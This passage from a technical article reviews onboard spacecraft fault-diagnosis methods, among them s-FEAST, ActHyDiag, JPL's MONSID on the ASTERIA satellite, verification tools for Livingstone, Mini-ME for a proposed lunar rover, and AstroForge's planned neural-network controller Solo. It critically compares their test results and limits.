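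| Method | Braking thrusters dead | Braking thrusters 80% weaker, forward thrusters stuck on at 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Greedy | 0.5 | 1.1 |
| Control barrier function | 39.7 | 3.6 |
| Sequential convex programming | 35.4 | 0.1 |
| s-FEAST, 80 simulated futures | 62.4 | 69.9 |
| s-FEAST, 200 simulated futures | 77.8 | 84.9 |

Touma and colleagues say that s-FEAST isolates faults faster and avoids collisions more reliably than passive or greedy methods. The results clearly support the claim about collisions, but whether s-FEAST diagnoses faults faster depends on the scenario. When the spacecraft started at rest near the obstacle with random dead components, the random and greedy methods diagnosed the fault about as well as s-FEAST but stayed safe in only about 17 per cent of trials. The two control methods had the opposite problem, diagnosing the fault correctly in only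 about 20 per cent of trials.

The results also depended heavily on computing power. The floating robot had 0.78 seconds for each decision, enough to simulate about 85 possible futures. With 80 futures, the simulated spacecraft hit the obstacle or left the permitted area in more than a third of trials with failed braking thrusters. The 90 per cent threshold applies to each step separately, so the risk can add up over a long manoeuvre.

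The real fault was also always one of the 40 on the list. There was no unknown mode, so a fault missing from the list could lead the planner to a confident but wrong diagnosis, which would make its estimates of collision risk wrong too. Ragan acknowledges that the method depends on listing the faults in advance and on an accurate model. Even on the test floor, the team had to correct the model for residual friction before the planner worked reliably.

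### Preparing the experiments in advance

Before any experiment on a damaged machine, the program must predict whether the test is safe without knowing what is broken. A test may also use up fuel or interrupt useful work. *Applying Active Diagnosis to Space Systems by On-Board Control Procedures* (Chanthery, Travé-Massuyès and colleagues, 2019) proposes a more restrictive arrangement called ActHyDiag, which computes the test plans beforehand. Engineers turn these plans into onboard control procedures, which are scripts that a satellite's software can run. They can then inspect and test a plan before they allow the satellite to use it.

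The satellite suspends the affected operations during a diagnostic session so the tests do not interfere with other commands. A session must not use resources that the satellite needs or force it out of its current operating mode. ActHyDiag also labels each ambiguous situation by whether further observations could resolve it. If they could not, there is no reason to risk a test. Otherwise, ActHyDiag searches for the least demanding plan, with a branch for each possible test result.

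The team tested this on a laboratory version of a satellite's data network, in which up to six instruments send data to a shared memory. A faulty instrument can block the network by sending very large packets. Healthy instruments then stop answering the computer's regular health checks, so they all look faulty. Ground operators typically deal with unclear faults by switching off one unit after another. ActHyDiag does something similar on board by closing and opening the instruments' network ports and checking which instruments respond.

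Chanthery and colleagues report two trials. The procedure correctly identified a lasting fault in instrument 3, but when the fault was temporary, it wrongly identified instrument 1 as the source. They attribute the error to the limits of the prototype and the lack of measurements inside the network. Testing can also remove evidence of the fault, since closing a port discards the packet that was causing the blockage.

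Preparing plans in advance has other drawbacks. The structure from which ActHyDiag derives its plans grew from 304 nodes for three instruments to 5,344 for four, and a long plan may not fit in a satellite's memory. Checking every branch could also take many test cases. Closing a port may lose some data, but it is reversible, and Titan's designers preferred reversible actions. The team had considered thruster faults as a test case but chose the network because it was simpler, so none of the experiments involved moving a spacecraft.

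## The ASTERIA satellite: checking the model that does the diagnosing

A mistake in a diagnostic model can look just like a fault in the machine. JPL engineers faced this problem between 2019 and 2021 while preparing MONSID, the program from the Athena rover test, for a telescope satellite called ASTERIA.

ASTERIA was a satellite about the size of a large shoebox. It left the International Space Station in November 2017 for a 90-day mission to show that a satellite that small could hold a telescope steady enough to measure starlight precisely. It succeeded, and JPL kept using it to try out new technology (Troesch, Mirza and colleagues, 2020, *MEXEC*). Its conventional fault protection was deliberately simple. *ASTERIA Operations Demonstrates the Value of Combining the Mission Assurance and Fault* (Donner, Di Pasquale and colleagues, 2018) reports that engineers reduced a list of over 100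 possible failures to about ten catch-all faults, partly because a complex system of monitors and responses could itself create new problems. A diagnostic model adds this kind of complexity, so its developers need good evidence that it is correct.

### How MONSID finds the faulty part

A MONSID model consists of connected components, each with forward equations that calculate its outputs from its inputs and reverse equations that calculate its inputs from its outputs. MONSID feeds the commands and sensor readings into the model and passes the results from component to component. Two values for the same quantity should agree within a tolerance the engineers set. If they don't, MONSID uses constraint suspension, Davis's method for the five-part circuit. MONSID ignores one component at a time and checks whether the disagreement disappears.

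*On Board Autonomous Health Assessment*, by Mackey, Fesq and colleagues, lists the components of the ASTERIA model. They included three reaction wheels, which turned the satellite by changing speed, and tachometers, which measured the wheels' speed. The model also included gyroscopes, sun sensors, a star tracker, a magnetometer, and magnetorquers, which are coils that push against the Earth's magnetic field. The last component represented the satellite's motion rather than a physical part, and included the effects of sunlight and thin air.

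The engineers modelled the tachometers separately from the wheels so that MONSID could distinguish a faulty wheel from a faulty sensor. Suppose the computer commands one wheel to spin at 1,000 revolutions per minute while the others keep a constant speed. The wheel's tachometer reads 700, but the gyroscopes show the satellite turning as it would if the wheel had reached 1,000.

| Component ignored | Remaining values for the wheel's speed | Do they agree? |
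|---|---|---|
| Wheel | 700 from the tachometer, 1,000 from the gyroscopes | No |
| Tachometer | 1,000 from the command, 1,000 from the gyroscopes | Yes |
| Gyroscopes | 1,000 from the command, 700 from the tachometer | No |

The tachometer is therefore at fault. If the gyroscopes had also implied 700, the fault would have been in the wheel.

A MONSID model describes only correct behavior, like the model of the five-part circuit and unlike those of Livingstone and Titan. The diagnosis therefore identifies the faulty part but not how it failed, and a program may need that information to choose a repair.

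Like a conventional monitor, MONSID ignores a momentary disagreement and reports a fault only when the number of bad results among the most recent ones passes a threshold. For example, if it received five sets of readings a second and required six bad results in the last ten, it would ignore a one-second disturbance and report a persistent fault after a little over one second.

### What the flight data revealed

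In 2019 the team recorded ASTERIA's attitude-control data five times a second and ran the model on the recordings. Mackey, Nikora and Kolcio report in *On-Board Autonomous Health Assessment* that the magnetorquers and the Earth's field did not interact as the satellite's commercial control unit predicted.

The torque from a magnetorquer is

τ = m × B

where m is the strength and direction of the coil's magnetism, B is the Earth's magnetic field at the satellite, and × is the vector cross product. An error in B carries over to the torque. If the coil is at right angles to the field and the prediction of the field's direction is 20 degrees off within the plane perpendicular to the coil, the predicted torque is also 20 degrees off, an error of about a third of its size. MONSID could then have blamed a healthy magnetorquer.

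The team replaced the control unit's prediction with the satellite's magnetometer readings. Here the model needed correcting, unlike on Athena, where similar discrepancies turned out to be faults in the rover. The new version relies more heavily on the magnetometer, since a wrong field reading now leads to a wrong expected torque. The magnetometer therefore needs to be a component that MONSID can diagnose as faulty.

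The recordings also contained real faults that nobody had noticed, all of them brief and harmless. The star tracker sometimes locked onto false targets, and the tachometers produced noise and errors. There was no independent list of such faults, so these cases can't show how many others MONSID missed.

### A test on the ground instead of in orbit

Nikora, Aleem and colleagues (2020) explain in *Demonstrating Assurance of Model-Based Fault Diagnosis Systems on an Operational Mission* that the team had chosen ASTERIA partly because of its age, since they expected the components under observation to fail. They also hoped to watch the attitude control lose effectiveness as the satellite fell back into the atmosphere. But in December 2019, about three months before the mission was due to end, ASTERIA stopped communicating, and MONSID never ran in orbit.

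The engineers moved the experiment to a ground testbed. JPL's *Arcsecond Space Telescope Enabling Research in Astrophysics Extended* lists three kinds of test data: recordings from the satellite, data from emulators of the attitude control and its environment, and data with artificial faults. The 2019 plan included measuring how often diagnoses were right or wrong, but Mackey, Nikora and Kolcio's summary of the results doesn't give those rates.

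*Demonstrations Of System-Level Autonomy For Spacecraft* describes a later, larger demonstration that included MONSID and ran on a workstation. A planner and executive called MEXEC scheduled the satellite's tasks, a navigation program worked out the satellite's orbit from pictures of other objects, and MONSID reported the health of the hardware. When engineers injected faults, MEXEC made different plans and tried different remedies. Beauchamp, Knapp and colleagues (2021), in *Results from the ASTERIA CubeSat Extended Mission Experiments*, report that the combined system could navigate without help from the ground even after a fault.

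In this closed loop, MEXEC starts a task only if the satellite's reported state meets the task's conditions. A false alarm about a wheel could cancel a useful observation, and a missed fault could let a task start on broken equipment.

Four problems can lead to a wrong or useless diagnosis, and each needs a different check. The model may be incorrect or incomplete. The inference engine, the general program that reasons from the model, may have a bug. Finally, there may be too few sensors to tell two faults apart, even with a perfect model and inference engine.

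### Errors in the model

JPL's assurance method starts by separating the model from the engine. *Assurance of Model-Based Fault Diagnosis* (Chung, Fesq and colleagues, 2018) describes a plan to check the two separately and then together. *Assurance of Model-Based Fault Diagnosis Techniques* (Chung, Nikora and colleagues, 2019) also describes preparations to measure speed, memory use, false alarms and missed faults.

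To check a model, engineers first test each component alone on simulated or recorded data and adjust its equations and tolerances. They then connect the components and test the whole model on data from the real system. Other engineers review it using checklists for each phase of a mission.

This process can catch errors like the magnetic mismatch. But recorded data cover only what the satellite happened to do. If a part was faulty throughout the recording, engineers may adjust the model until the fault counts as normal. A tolerance wide enough to accept all the noise in the data may also hide a small fault.

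Errors can also enter a diagnostic model through documentation. Kolcio, Prather and colleagues warn in *Towards a Fault Management Analysis Tool for Model Centric Systems* that modellers often rely on documents that are out of date or describe the wrong version of the hardware. To avoid this, they propose extracting the model's layout from CAESAR, the software in which JPL engineers keep the current design of a spacecraft. They tried this on a simplified heat-recovery system, but the components' equations still had to be written by hand. This method keeps the diagnostic model up to date with the design, but it would also copy any error in the design data.

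Some errors are contradictions within the model, and engineers can find them without any data. *From Livingstone to SMV* (Pecheur and Simmons, 2000) describes a program that translates Livingstone models into the language of SMV, a model checker. SMV represents a set of states as a logical condition, such as "valve 1 is open", so it can handle the whole set at once, whereas SPIN, which researchers had used on the Remote Agent's executive, examines states one at a time.

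The program translates the model and the property to check into SMV code, then translates SMV's answer back, so engineers never have to read or write SMV code. A typical property is that a high flow through valve 1 must be reachable from any state without a failure. If the property is false, SMV lists the states that lead to the violation, but engineers must still work out which detail of those states caused it.

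Two automatic checks look for common mistakes in the rules by which a component changes mode. Suppose the model of a closed valve has these rules:

- The valve opens if it receives an "open" command.
- The valve stays closed if the pressure behind it is low.

If the command arrives while the pressure is low, both rules apply, and the valve would have to be open and closed at once. No working valve could satisfy the model, so Livingstone could only attribute the readings to a failure. The first check tests for such overlaps. The second tests for situations that no rule covers, such as high pressure with no command, where the next mode is undefined.

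The method works on large models. Pecheur and Simmons took less than a minute to check a model with about 10⁵⁰ states, which described a plant for making rocket fuel on Mars, partly because every state was within three steps of the start. They also found several minor bugs in the Deep Space 1 models, which the team had already tested extensively by other means. However, a model can pass every check and still describe a valve wrongly, as long as the description is consistent.

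### What the model leaves out

The check for situations without a rule finds gaps only inside components already in the model, so it can't detect that a whole component, failure mode or physical effect is missing.

If a Livingstone model lacks the right failure mode, the program may choose a wrong one or fall back on "unknown". MONSID has no list of failures, but its model of normal behavior can be incomplete. If the ASTERIA model had left out drag from the thin air, it would not have predicted the slight turning that drag causes when no wheel or coil is pushing the satellite. MONSID would then have had to attribute the difference to a faulty component.

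JPL therefore checks completeness separately from correctness, again with reviews, tests and checklists. A checklist can remind engineers of omissions that someone has found before. The main safeguard against other omissions is to run the model alongside the real machine for a long time and investigate every disagreement between them. This won't reveal a missing failure mode until that failure happens.

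### Testing the program itself

Pecheur and Simmons took the engine for granted, much as programmers trust a compiler. Their argument was that Livingstone changes little from one mission to the next, so its designers can verify it once. Lindsey and Pecheur, in *Simulation-Based Verification of Autonomous Controllers via Livingstone PathFinder*, instead tested the actual program. Their tool, Livingstone PathFinder (LPF), connects Livingstone to a simulator and follows a script of possible commands and faults:

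1. LPF takes the next event from the script and applies it to the simulator.
2. If the event is a command, LPF also passes it to Livingstone. If it is a fault, Livingstone isn't told.
3. LPF gives Livingstone the simulator's new sensor readings, and Livingstone updates its diagnoses.
4. LPF compares the diagnoses with the faults it has injected.
5. LPF later returns both programs to a saved state and tries another branch of the script.

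Lindsey and Pecheur ran LPF on a model of the propellant system of NASA's X-34, an experimental space vehicle. The model had 535 components. A script that combined commands and single faults in many orders led to 10,216 states, and the run took more than three hours. The number of errors depended on what counted as one:

| What counts as an error | Errors | Errors of practical interest |
|---|---|---|
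| None of the diagnoses matches the true state | 9,621 | 137 |
| Every diagnosis includes a fault that has not occurred | 5 | 5 |

Most of the 9,621 errors were faults that had not yet had a visible effect. A stuck valve, for instance, goes unnoticed until somebody tries to move it. Lindsey and Pecheur therefore preferred the second definition, which spares engineers thousands of pointless reports. However, a program that never diagnosed any fault would also pass under it.

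One of the five errors involved a valve that stayed open after a command to close. Livingstone diagnosed either a fault in the switch that reports the valve's position or an unknown fault, and never listed the correct diagnosis. Specialists traced the error to the model, whose estimates of each fault's likelihood needed adjusting.

An earlier run had exposed a bug in the engine. Livingstone gave one list of diagnoses under LPF and a different list when the researchers replayed the same events directly. The lists differed because Livingstone did not restore its internal data properly when it returned to a saved state. Checking the model alone could not have found this bug, though a spacecraft might never have triggered it. The developers corrected it in the next release.

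LPF's search is exhaustive only within its script. The X-34 model has about 10⁵⁵ states, so 10,216 is a tiny sample. By default, the simulator uses the same model as Livingstone. This helps isolate errors in the engine, because any wrong diagnosis must come from the program, its settings or a lack of information. But as in the Saturn simulation, a mistake that the model and the simulator share can go unnoticed.

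Mahtab (2004), in *Automated Verification of Model-based Programs Under Uncertainty*, used a similar approach for Titan. Because a program that controls real hardware can always fail, Mahtab's tool looks for the most likely failures. It runs the real Titan software on a simulated mission, such as an arrival at Mars, and lists the most likely ways the program would miss its goal, so that developers can work on those first. The method assumes that the failure probabilities in the plant model are correct, and the ranking is unreliable if they aren't.

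How strict such tests should be depends on what the program is allowed to do. *A Tool Chain for the V&V of NASA Cryogenic Fuel Loading* cites an aviation software standard that requires a monitoring device to be verified as strictly as the system it monitors. By that standard, the software that diagnoses an engine during a braking burn must be verified as strictly as the software that fires the engine.

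### Faults that no sensor can separate

A system is diagnosable for a pair of conditions if its commands and sensor readings are always enough to tell them apart. *Formal Verification of Diagnosability via Symbolic Model Checking* (Cimatti, Pecheur and Cavada, 2003) illustrates this with two valves. When a solenoid valve opens, it lets in gas that pushes open a pneumatic valve, which controls the flow to an engine. Sensors report the position of the pneumatic valve, but the solenoid valve has no sensor.

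Suppose both valves are closed, the position sensors work, and the computer commands the solenoid valve to open. Here are two possible histories:

| | Solenoid valve | Pneumatic valve | Position reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| History A | Stuck closed | Healthy, but receives no gas | Closed |
| History B | Opens | Stuck closed | Closed |

The commands and readings are the same in both histories, so no program can determine which valve is stuck. Repeating the command won't help. A pressure sensor between the valves would distinguish the two histories, because it would read low in history A and high in history B.

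Cimatti and colleagues call two such histories a critical pair. If obs(σ) stands for the commands and readings in a history σ, then conditions C₁ and C₂ are diagnosable exactly when there are no possible histories σ₁ and σ₂ such that

obs(σ₁) = obs(σ₂), σ₁ ends in C₁, and σ₂ ends in C₂.

In practice, engineers also specify when the program must be able to make the distinction, since it can't reasonably be expected to detect a stuck valve before anyone has tried to move it. They can leave out pairs of faults that call for the same repair, such as faults in the two thruster valves on Deep Space 1.

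To search for critical pairs, Cimatti and colleagues make two copies of the model, give them the same commands and require them to produce the same readings. A model checker then looks for a way to bring one copy into C₁ and the other into C₂. They applied this method to the X-34 model, which has about 800 variables. Programs that used the same kind of data structure as the original SMV found no answer in 24 hours. A newer method based on a solver for logical formulas answered every question in less than two seconds. The work also uncovered a missing statement in the model that earlier tests had repeatedly missed.

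A positive result means that an ideal program could distinguish the two conditions. Livingstone might still fail to, because it discards unlikely histories to save time. The method also ignores probability, so a critical pair may involve a combination of failures that is too rare to matter. If the real sensors are noisier than those in the model, two histories that differ in the model may look the same in flight.

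MONSID's developers use a simpler test that needs only the layout of the model. It sorts components into ambiguity groups, whose members MONSID cannot tell apart. In the reaction-wheel example, without the gyroscopes MONSID could compare only the command and the tachometer reading, so the wheel and the tachometer would form one group. Kolcio and colleagues recommend running this test during spacecraft design, when engineers can add a sensor to split a group or see what they would lose by removing a sensor.

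### Diagnosis and control in one simulation

Recorded flight data are also limited as a test because they don't change in response to the software's decisions. If a diagnostic program shuts down a faulty reaction wheel, the other wheels have to compensate, so their readings change even though nothing else has broken. The program must not mistake this change for a second fault.

A team from JPL, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and MONSID's developer, Okean Solutions, built a simulation that includes this feedback. *Simulating Fault Protection and GNC Interactions for System-Level Behavior Assessments* (Fesq, Sternberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated spacecraft with spare sensors and actuators, and users can inject several faults at once. MONSID passes its diagnoses to a program that chooses the spacecraft's operating mode. This program checks whether enough working parts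 remain to control the spacecraft's attitude. If so, the spacecraft can continue with reduced performance instead of entering safe mode.

Fesq and colleagues present this as a first version that can also be used to test other responses. The simulation can expose bad interactions between diagnosis and control before a mission depends on either. However, its magnetorquers, wheels and sensors follow equations that people wrote, so engineers would still need flight data to find a mismatch like the one on ASTERIA.

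## A proposed lunar rover: moving the reasoning before flight

Livingstone and Titan search for a diagnosis in flight, so the time they need depends on what has broken. Spacecraft designers prefer software with a known running time. *Scalable Model-Based Discrete Mode Estimation for a Lunar Rover Power System*, a 2026 paper by Gomez, Hasnain and colleagues, tests a program that does most of the diagnostic reasoning before launch. The program, Mini-ME (Miniature Mode Estimation), is based on a 2001 design. The group includes Williams, Ingham and Chung, who also worked on Titan. Their test case was a simplified power system for Endurance, a rover that NASA may send to the far side of the Moon.

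### Two thousand kilometres, mostly at night

Endurance would collect rock and soil at 12 sites in the South Pole–Aitken basin, the Moon's largest and oldest known impact basin. Keane, Tikoo and Elliott (2023) describe two versions of the mission in *Endurance*. In one, the rover would drive 2,000 km and deliver its samples to astronauts near the south pole. In the other, it would drive 1,750 km to a robotic craft that would fly the samples to Earth. Detours around obstacles too small to appear on orbital maps would raise these distances to about 2,350 and 2,050 km. Gomez and colleagues write that the rover would have to travel at least 2,500 km, but they may have confused the length of the route with the width of the basin, which is about 2,500 km. A 2026 summary by Keane and Comandur, also titled *Endurance*, gives the distance as over 2,000 km.

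Gomez and colleagues also describe the region as heavily shadowed. Shadows are long near the pole, but the planned route avoids places that never get sunlight, and most of the darkness is lunar night, which lasts about two weeks. The rover would take its samples by day, so it would cover more than 60 per cent of the distance at night, using headlights and stopping every 10 metres to photograph the ground ahead.

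The rover would need onboard diagnosis mainly because it would often be out of contact with Earth. Signal delay, the usual reason, hardly matters here because a radio signal reaches the Moon in little more than a second. The rover could communicate only through a relay satellite. After the first year it would be in contact for three hours a day, and on the northern route the satellite could be out of view for up to six days every month. The rover would keep driving during such a gap. If it met a fault it could not handle, it would stop and wait for contact with Earth.

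Keane and colleagues calculated how reliable the rover must be to finish on time despite these stops. It can average one minor fault every 6 km if operators resolve each in 3 hours, and one major fault every 16 km if each takes 7 hours. Over 2,350 km, that means about 390 minor and 150 major faults, which would take three months in total to resolve. If each fault stopped the rover for a full day, as often happens when a drive is interrupted on Mars, the total would be about a year and a half, more than the 1.1 years the schedule for this route has to spare.

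Even one fault every 6 km would be a large improvement. The Curiosity rover drove 21 km in its first seven years on Mars, and problems interrupted 65 of its drives, or one every 330 metres. Keane and colleagues warn against a direct comparison, because many of those interruptions happened when operators misjudged distant terrain, and Endurance would assess the terrain itself as it drove. In June 2026 NASA reported that a half-size prototype had driven 26 km, about 1 per cent of Endurance's planned distance, across a Californian desert with minimal intervention.

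The power system matters most when the rover has to wait. A radioisotope generator, which turns the heat of radioactive decay into electricity, would supply 245 watts at first and 213 watts by the end of the mission. Driving at night could take 252 watts, including a design allowance, and the battery would cover the shortfall. A stopped rover would need only about 47 watts, leaving 166 watts to spare at the end of the mission, and could wait for days. But if a fault drew more than the spare power, the battery would run down even while the rover was stopped, and nobody on Earth would know during a gap in contact.

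Keane and colleagues want the onboard software to identify every fault but respond to only some of them. Mini-ME fits that role because Gomez and colleagues tested its diagnoses without connecting them to any repair. The mission is still uncertain. Jozwiak (2026) wrote in *South Pole-Aitken basin sample Return and eXploration (SPARX) Science Definition Team Report* that NASA was still reviewing a science team's recommendations for it.

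### Listing the combinations before launch

Gomez and colleagues describe the power system with two variables. The charge rate can be nominal, abnormally low, higher than nominal, or "not charging". The activity rate, which is the load on the system, can be at background level, nominal, or lower or higher than expected. Together, the variables give at most 16 combinations.

Engineers supply the modes, the commands, the probability of each change of mode and the probability of each reading in each mode. A compiler on the ground then prepares the model:

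1. It lists every combination of modes.
2. It removes the combinations that are physically impossible.
3. For each command, it calculates the probability of moving from any remaining combination to any other.
4. It stores these probabilities, together with those of the readings, in a file for the rover.

In flight, Mini-ME only has to update its belief state, using the prediction and correction steps from Titan's definition. With 16 combinations, the prediction takes at most 16 × 16 = 256 multiplications, whether or not the rover is healthy.

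A search's workload varies more. When Gomez and colleagues ran a Livingstone-like search on the same power system, it tested few candidates during normal operation and many more at the start and end of a fault, so it was slowest when the rover most needed a diagnosis.

Mini-ME also keeps a probability for every permitted combination, so it can't discard the true one before its symptoms appear, as Titan can. But it can't diagnose a combination that the compiler has wrongly removed as impossible.

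### An extra load

With no rover to test, Gomez and colleagues simulated a battery as a voltage source with an internal resistance. They modelled driving, communications and heating as resistors that the program could switch on and off, and the constant background load as another resistor. Fixed thresholds turned the simulated currents into labels such as "nominal", much as Livingstone's monitors had done.

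In the main test, the rover began to drive about 70 seconds into a two-minute episode. At the same moment, an extra load of 1.5 ohms began drawing more current from the battery. Mini-ME changed its estimate to "not charging" and "higher than expected load". When the extra load disappeared at about 95 seconds, the estimate returned to a normal driving load.

This result is correct but doesn't identify the cause, so it is closer to fault detection than to the fault isolation Gomez and colleagues describe. A "higher than expected load" could come from a short circuit, a jammed wheel or a heater that failed to switch off, and each needs a different response. The label "not charging" is also ambiguous. In a test without faults, Mini-ME reported it as soon as the rover started driving because the motors were using more power than the source supplied, even though the source was still connected.

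### Wrong labels and slow reactions

A label can be wrong even when the power system is healthy. Gomez and colleagues first added random noise to the currents, which did not change the diagnosis. They then corrupted the labels directly, giving each of the two labels a 10 per cent chance of changing to a neighbouring value at every time step. At least one label was therefore wrong in about 19 per cent of steps.

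The effect of the wrong labels depended on how reliable the model assumed the readings to be. One version assumed that every reading matched the true mode, so Mini-ME had to accept each wrong label, and its diagnosis jumped back and forth. In the other version, a reading only made a mode more probable. A few wrong labels still caused brief errors while the rover was driving, but none lasted. The same was true when the researchers combined the corrupted labels with the extra load.

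A simplified case shows why. Suppose the label can only be "normal" or "high", and that at each step an unexpected load has a 1 per cent chance of appearing or, if it is already there, of going away. The system starts out healthy, and then the label reads "high" several times in a row. The probability that there really is an unexpected load depends on how often the model expects labels to be wrong:

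| Expected rate of wrong labels | After one "high" | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 10% | 8% | 48% | 89% |
| 30% | 2% | 7% | 17% |

At an expected error rate of 10 per cent, one wrong label does no harm, but a real fault becomes the more likely explanation only at the third reading. At 30 per cent, it takes five readings. A delay of a few readings hardly matters for a load that slowly drains a battery. Persistence counts in conventional fault protection also trade speed of response for resistance to noise, but the count is fixed for each monitor, while a belief update needs less evidence for a common fault than for a rare one.

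The errors in the test were also easy to handle because each wrong label was independent of the one before, so three in a row were rare. A current sensor stuck at a high value would give the same wrong reading every time, and after a few steps Mini-ME would assign a high probability to a fault that didn't exist. It could not diagnose the broken sensor because the two-variable model has no mode for one. Livingstone's models did include such modes, and on Deep Space 1 it correctly identified a sensor failure.

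### What the run times compare

For comparison, Gomez and colleagues wrote two simplified versions of Livingstone's conflict-directed search. One checked candidates by unit propagation, the fast but incomplete method that Livingstone used. The other used Z3, a modern solver that makes a full logical check. All the programs processed the episode with the extra load:

| Program | Treatment of readings | Total time (seconds) | Memory added while running (MB) |
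|---|---|---|---|
| Mini-ME | Certain | 0.0085 | 0.24 |
| Mini-ME | Probable | 0.0537 | 0.2 |
| Search with unit propagation | Certain | 1.8848 | 1.8 |
| Search with Z3 | Certain | 6.6815 | 1.8 |

When sensor readings were certain, Mini-ME was about 220 times faster than the first search and nearly 800 times faster than the second. Gomez and colleagues call the extra time needed for probable readings negligible. Those readings made Mini-ME six times slower, though 0.05 seconds is still very little for a two-minute episode. A rover with noisy sensors would need this slower version, which was 35 times faster than the search with unit propagation, even though that search had the easier task of ignoring the probabilities of readings.

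The test was unfair to the search in other ways. Conflict-directed search is useful when there are far too many combinations to try, as in the simulated arrival at Saturn. Here there were only 16, so a program could have tried them all. The version with unit propagation also found no conflicts during the episode, which Gomez and colleagues attribute to the method's limited reasoning. Without conflicts, it was an ordinary best-first search with the added overhead of conflict handling.

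All the programs were written in Python, a slow language, and ran on an ordinary computer, so the ratios could be quite different in compiled code on a rover's processor. The results do support the narrower conclusion that, for a small system, using a table prepared in advance is faster than searching and takes a predictable amount of time.

### Does it scale?

Gomez and colleagues go further. They argue that compilation makes the method suitable for complex systems, because a search has to explore more and more candidates as a system grows, while Mini-ME's cost remains predictable. It does remain predictable, but it also grows, and very fast. If every variable has four values and nothing is impossible, the numbers are as follows:

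| Variables | Combinations | Transition probabilities for each command |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 | 256 |
| 5 | 1,024 | About 1 million |
| 10 | About 1 million | About 1.1 × 10¹² |

At eight bytes per number, the table for five variables takes 8 megabytes, and the table for ten takes almost 9 terabytes. Endurance is planned to have 16 gigabytes of data storage. A good compiler would leave out impossible combinations and transitions, which might save a lot of space, but not enough for a whole spacecraft. Livingstone's model for Deep Space 1 had 57 components. With just two modes each, they would have 2⁵⁷, or about 10¹⁷, combinations, and storing a single probability for each would take over a million terabytes.

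A full list is therefore practical only if engineers divide the machine into small groups and keep a separate belief state for each. Sixteen groups of five variables would have 16 × 1,024 = 16,384 combinations in total, which is manageable. But the groups can no longer share all their evidence. If a failing power supply slows a wheel and cools an instrument, separate estimators for mobility and temperature may report two unrelated faults. To find the common cause, the estimators would have to exchange information, and the engineers would have to decide before launch which connections matter. Circular dependencies, which also ruled out Titan's separate tables, are hard to avoid on a rover with a heated battery.

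A compiler could also do only part of the work before launch, determining which sets of modes each reading rules out and leaving a short search in flight to rank the remaining combinations. This would need much less memory than a full list, but the running time would again depend on the fault.

Gomez and colleagues leave larger models, which would include the rover's temperature control and mobility, to future work. They tested only one size of model, so "scalable" in their title is still an expectation.

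Compilation doesn't make the model more accurate either. The researchers set the thresholds and probabilities by hand, using currents from the same simulator they then used for the tests, so a mistake about the real hardware could pass unnoticed, as with Livingstone at Saturn. The generator would also supply 13 per cent less power by the end of the mission than at the start, so a charging current that was once abnormally low might become normal. If engineers on Earth noticed the change, they could recompile the model with new numbers and send it to the rover. Gomez and colleagues suggest that a program could instead learn the probabilities from data, which would make the model easier to adapt to ageing hardware.

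## AstroForge's Solo: learned models in place of engineered ones

Engineers wrote the rules in almost all the models described so far, from Davis's adders to the lunar rover's power system. AstroForge, an American start-up that wants to mine metals from asteroids, plans to put a trained neural network in charge of a spacecraft. A program trains such a network by feeding it many examples and adjusting its internal numbers, often millions of them, until its outputs are right often enough. The network has no list of components and failure modes.

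### Two flights, neither yet launched

AstroForge's Solo is a transformer, the type of network behind today's chatbots. Clubic's *Un vaisseau spatial piloté par une IA* reports that Solo monitors nearly 2,500 sensors for anomalies and decides what to do next. It runs on top of AstroForge's existing flight software, which the company describes as deterministic and based on physics. Solo would choose the actions and the flight software would carry them out, much as the Remote Agent worked through Deep Space 1's ordinary flight software.

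Solo will first fly in shadow mode on DeepSpace-2, a 200-kilogram probe bound for a metallic asteroid. It will analyse the sensor data and propose decisions, but the probe will not carry them out. On its second flight, Autonomy-1, Solo will control the spacecraft. AstroForge says this will be the first mission to run from separation to its end without any commands from the ground (Wall, 2026, *Asteroid-mining company AstroForge to launch world's 1st autonomous space mission in 2027*). Sputnik 1 also had no command receiver, but it did not have to make decisions. Autonomy-1 is to fly in Earth orbit, send one-way telemetry, and operate COMPASS, a NASA instrument for studying the Sun.

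Neither spacecraft has launched. AstroForge's *DeepSpace-2* page gives a launch date in the last quarter of 2026, but the probe shares a rocket with the lunar lander IM-3, which NASA's schedule puts in early 2027, according to Jspace News' *Intuitive Machines revenue rises to $269 million in Q3* (2026). Autonomy-1 depends on the first flight of Stoke Space's Nova rocket. The Vanguard USA's *Stoke Space moves Nova upper stage to Moses Lake for testing* reports that the rocket's upper stage was only starting its test campaign in October 2026, with a launch planned for the first part of 2027. If both dates hold, AstroForge may have only a few months to learn from the trial before Solo takes control.

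### What happened to Odin

AstroForge gives three reasons for the plan: deep-space probes have limited contact with Earth, ground stations are expensive, and each mission needs a team of specialists. Clubic gives the example of the asteroid mission OSIRIS-REx, which had about a hundred operators working in eight-hour shifts.

AstroForge had already lost a probe, Odin, that it could not reach. According to Snowden's *Odin't*, the company built Odin in less than ten months for about $3.5 million and gave it a 30 per cent chance of success. After it launched on 26 February 2025, nearly every ground station failed in some way. One transmitted with the wrong polarization and another pointed in the wrong direction. Gialich's *Earning the Learnings* adds that a large dish in India spent all of an eight-hour pass receiving a test signal that the operators couldn't switch off.

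An amateur with a 22-metre dish in Germany picked up the first signal, 13 seconds long, about seven hours into the flight. Odin's batteries could last only two and a half hours, so its solar panels must have been supplying some power. A second signal came at about 16 hours. The company never established reliable contact, and according to The Space Review, it admitted on 6 March that the mission was over.

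Odin might have been lost even if it had needed no commands. AstroForge's leading theory is that the solar panels did not fully extend, a problem that tests before shipment had shown signs of. In that case, Odin's conventional safe mode was probably already trying to deploy them again, and if a hinge was jammed, diagnosing the fault would not have freed it. Solo could have helped if Odin was healthy and waiting for instructions, but AstroForge would still have needed a working ground station to receive Odin's finding on whether the asteroid was metallic.

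AstroForge's first response was also conventional. Snowden lists five lessons: transmit a beacon automatically at start-up, assume that ground stations will fail, test the spacecraft in its flight configuration, check every station independently, and simplify the mission. None involves onboard AI. The company wants to depend less on the ground because of what happened to Odin, but the mission is weak evidence that a neural network is the remedy.

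The slow radio link is a better argument for diagnosing faults on board. Gialich writes in *Flight Software at AstroForge* that DeepSpace-2 may travel 20 million kilometres from Earth, where it can send only about 1,000 bits per second. At that rate, sending one 16-bit reading from each of 2,500 sensors would take about 40 seconds. A program on board could read all the sensors many times a second, so it could use evidence that engineers on Earth would receive too late. This advantage would apply to both learned and engineered models.

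### Faults that nobody wrote down

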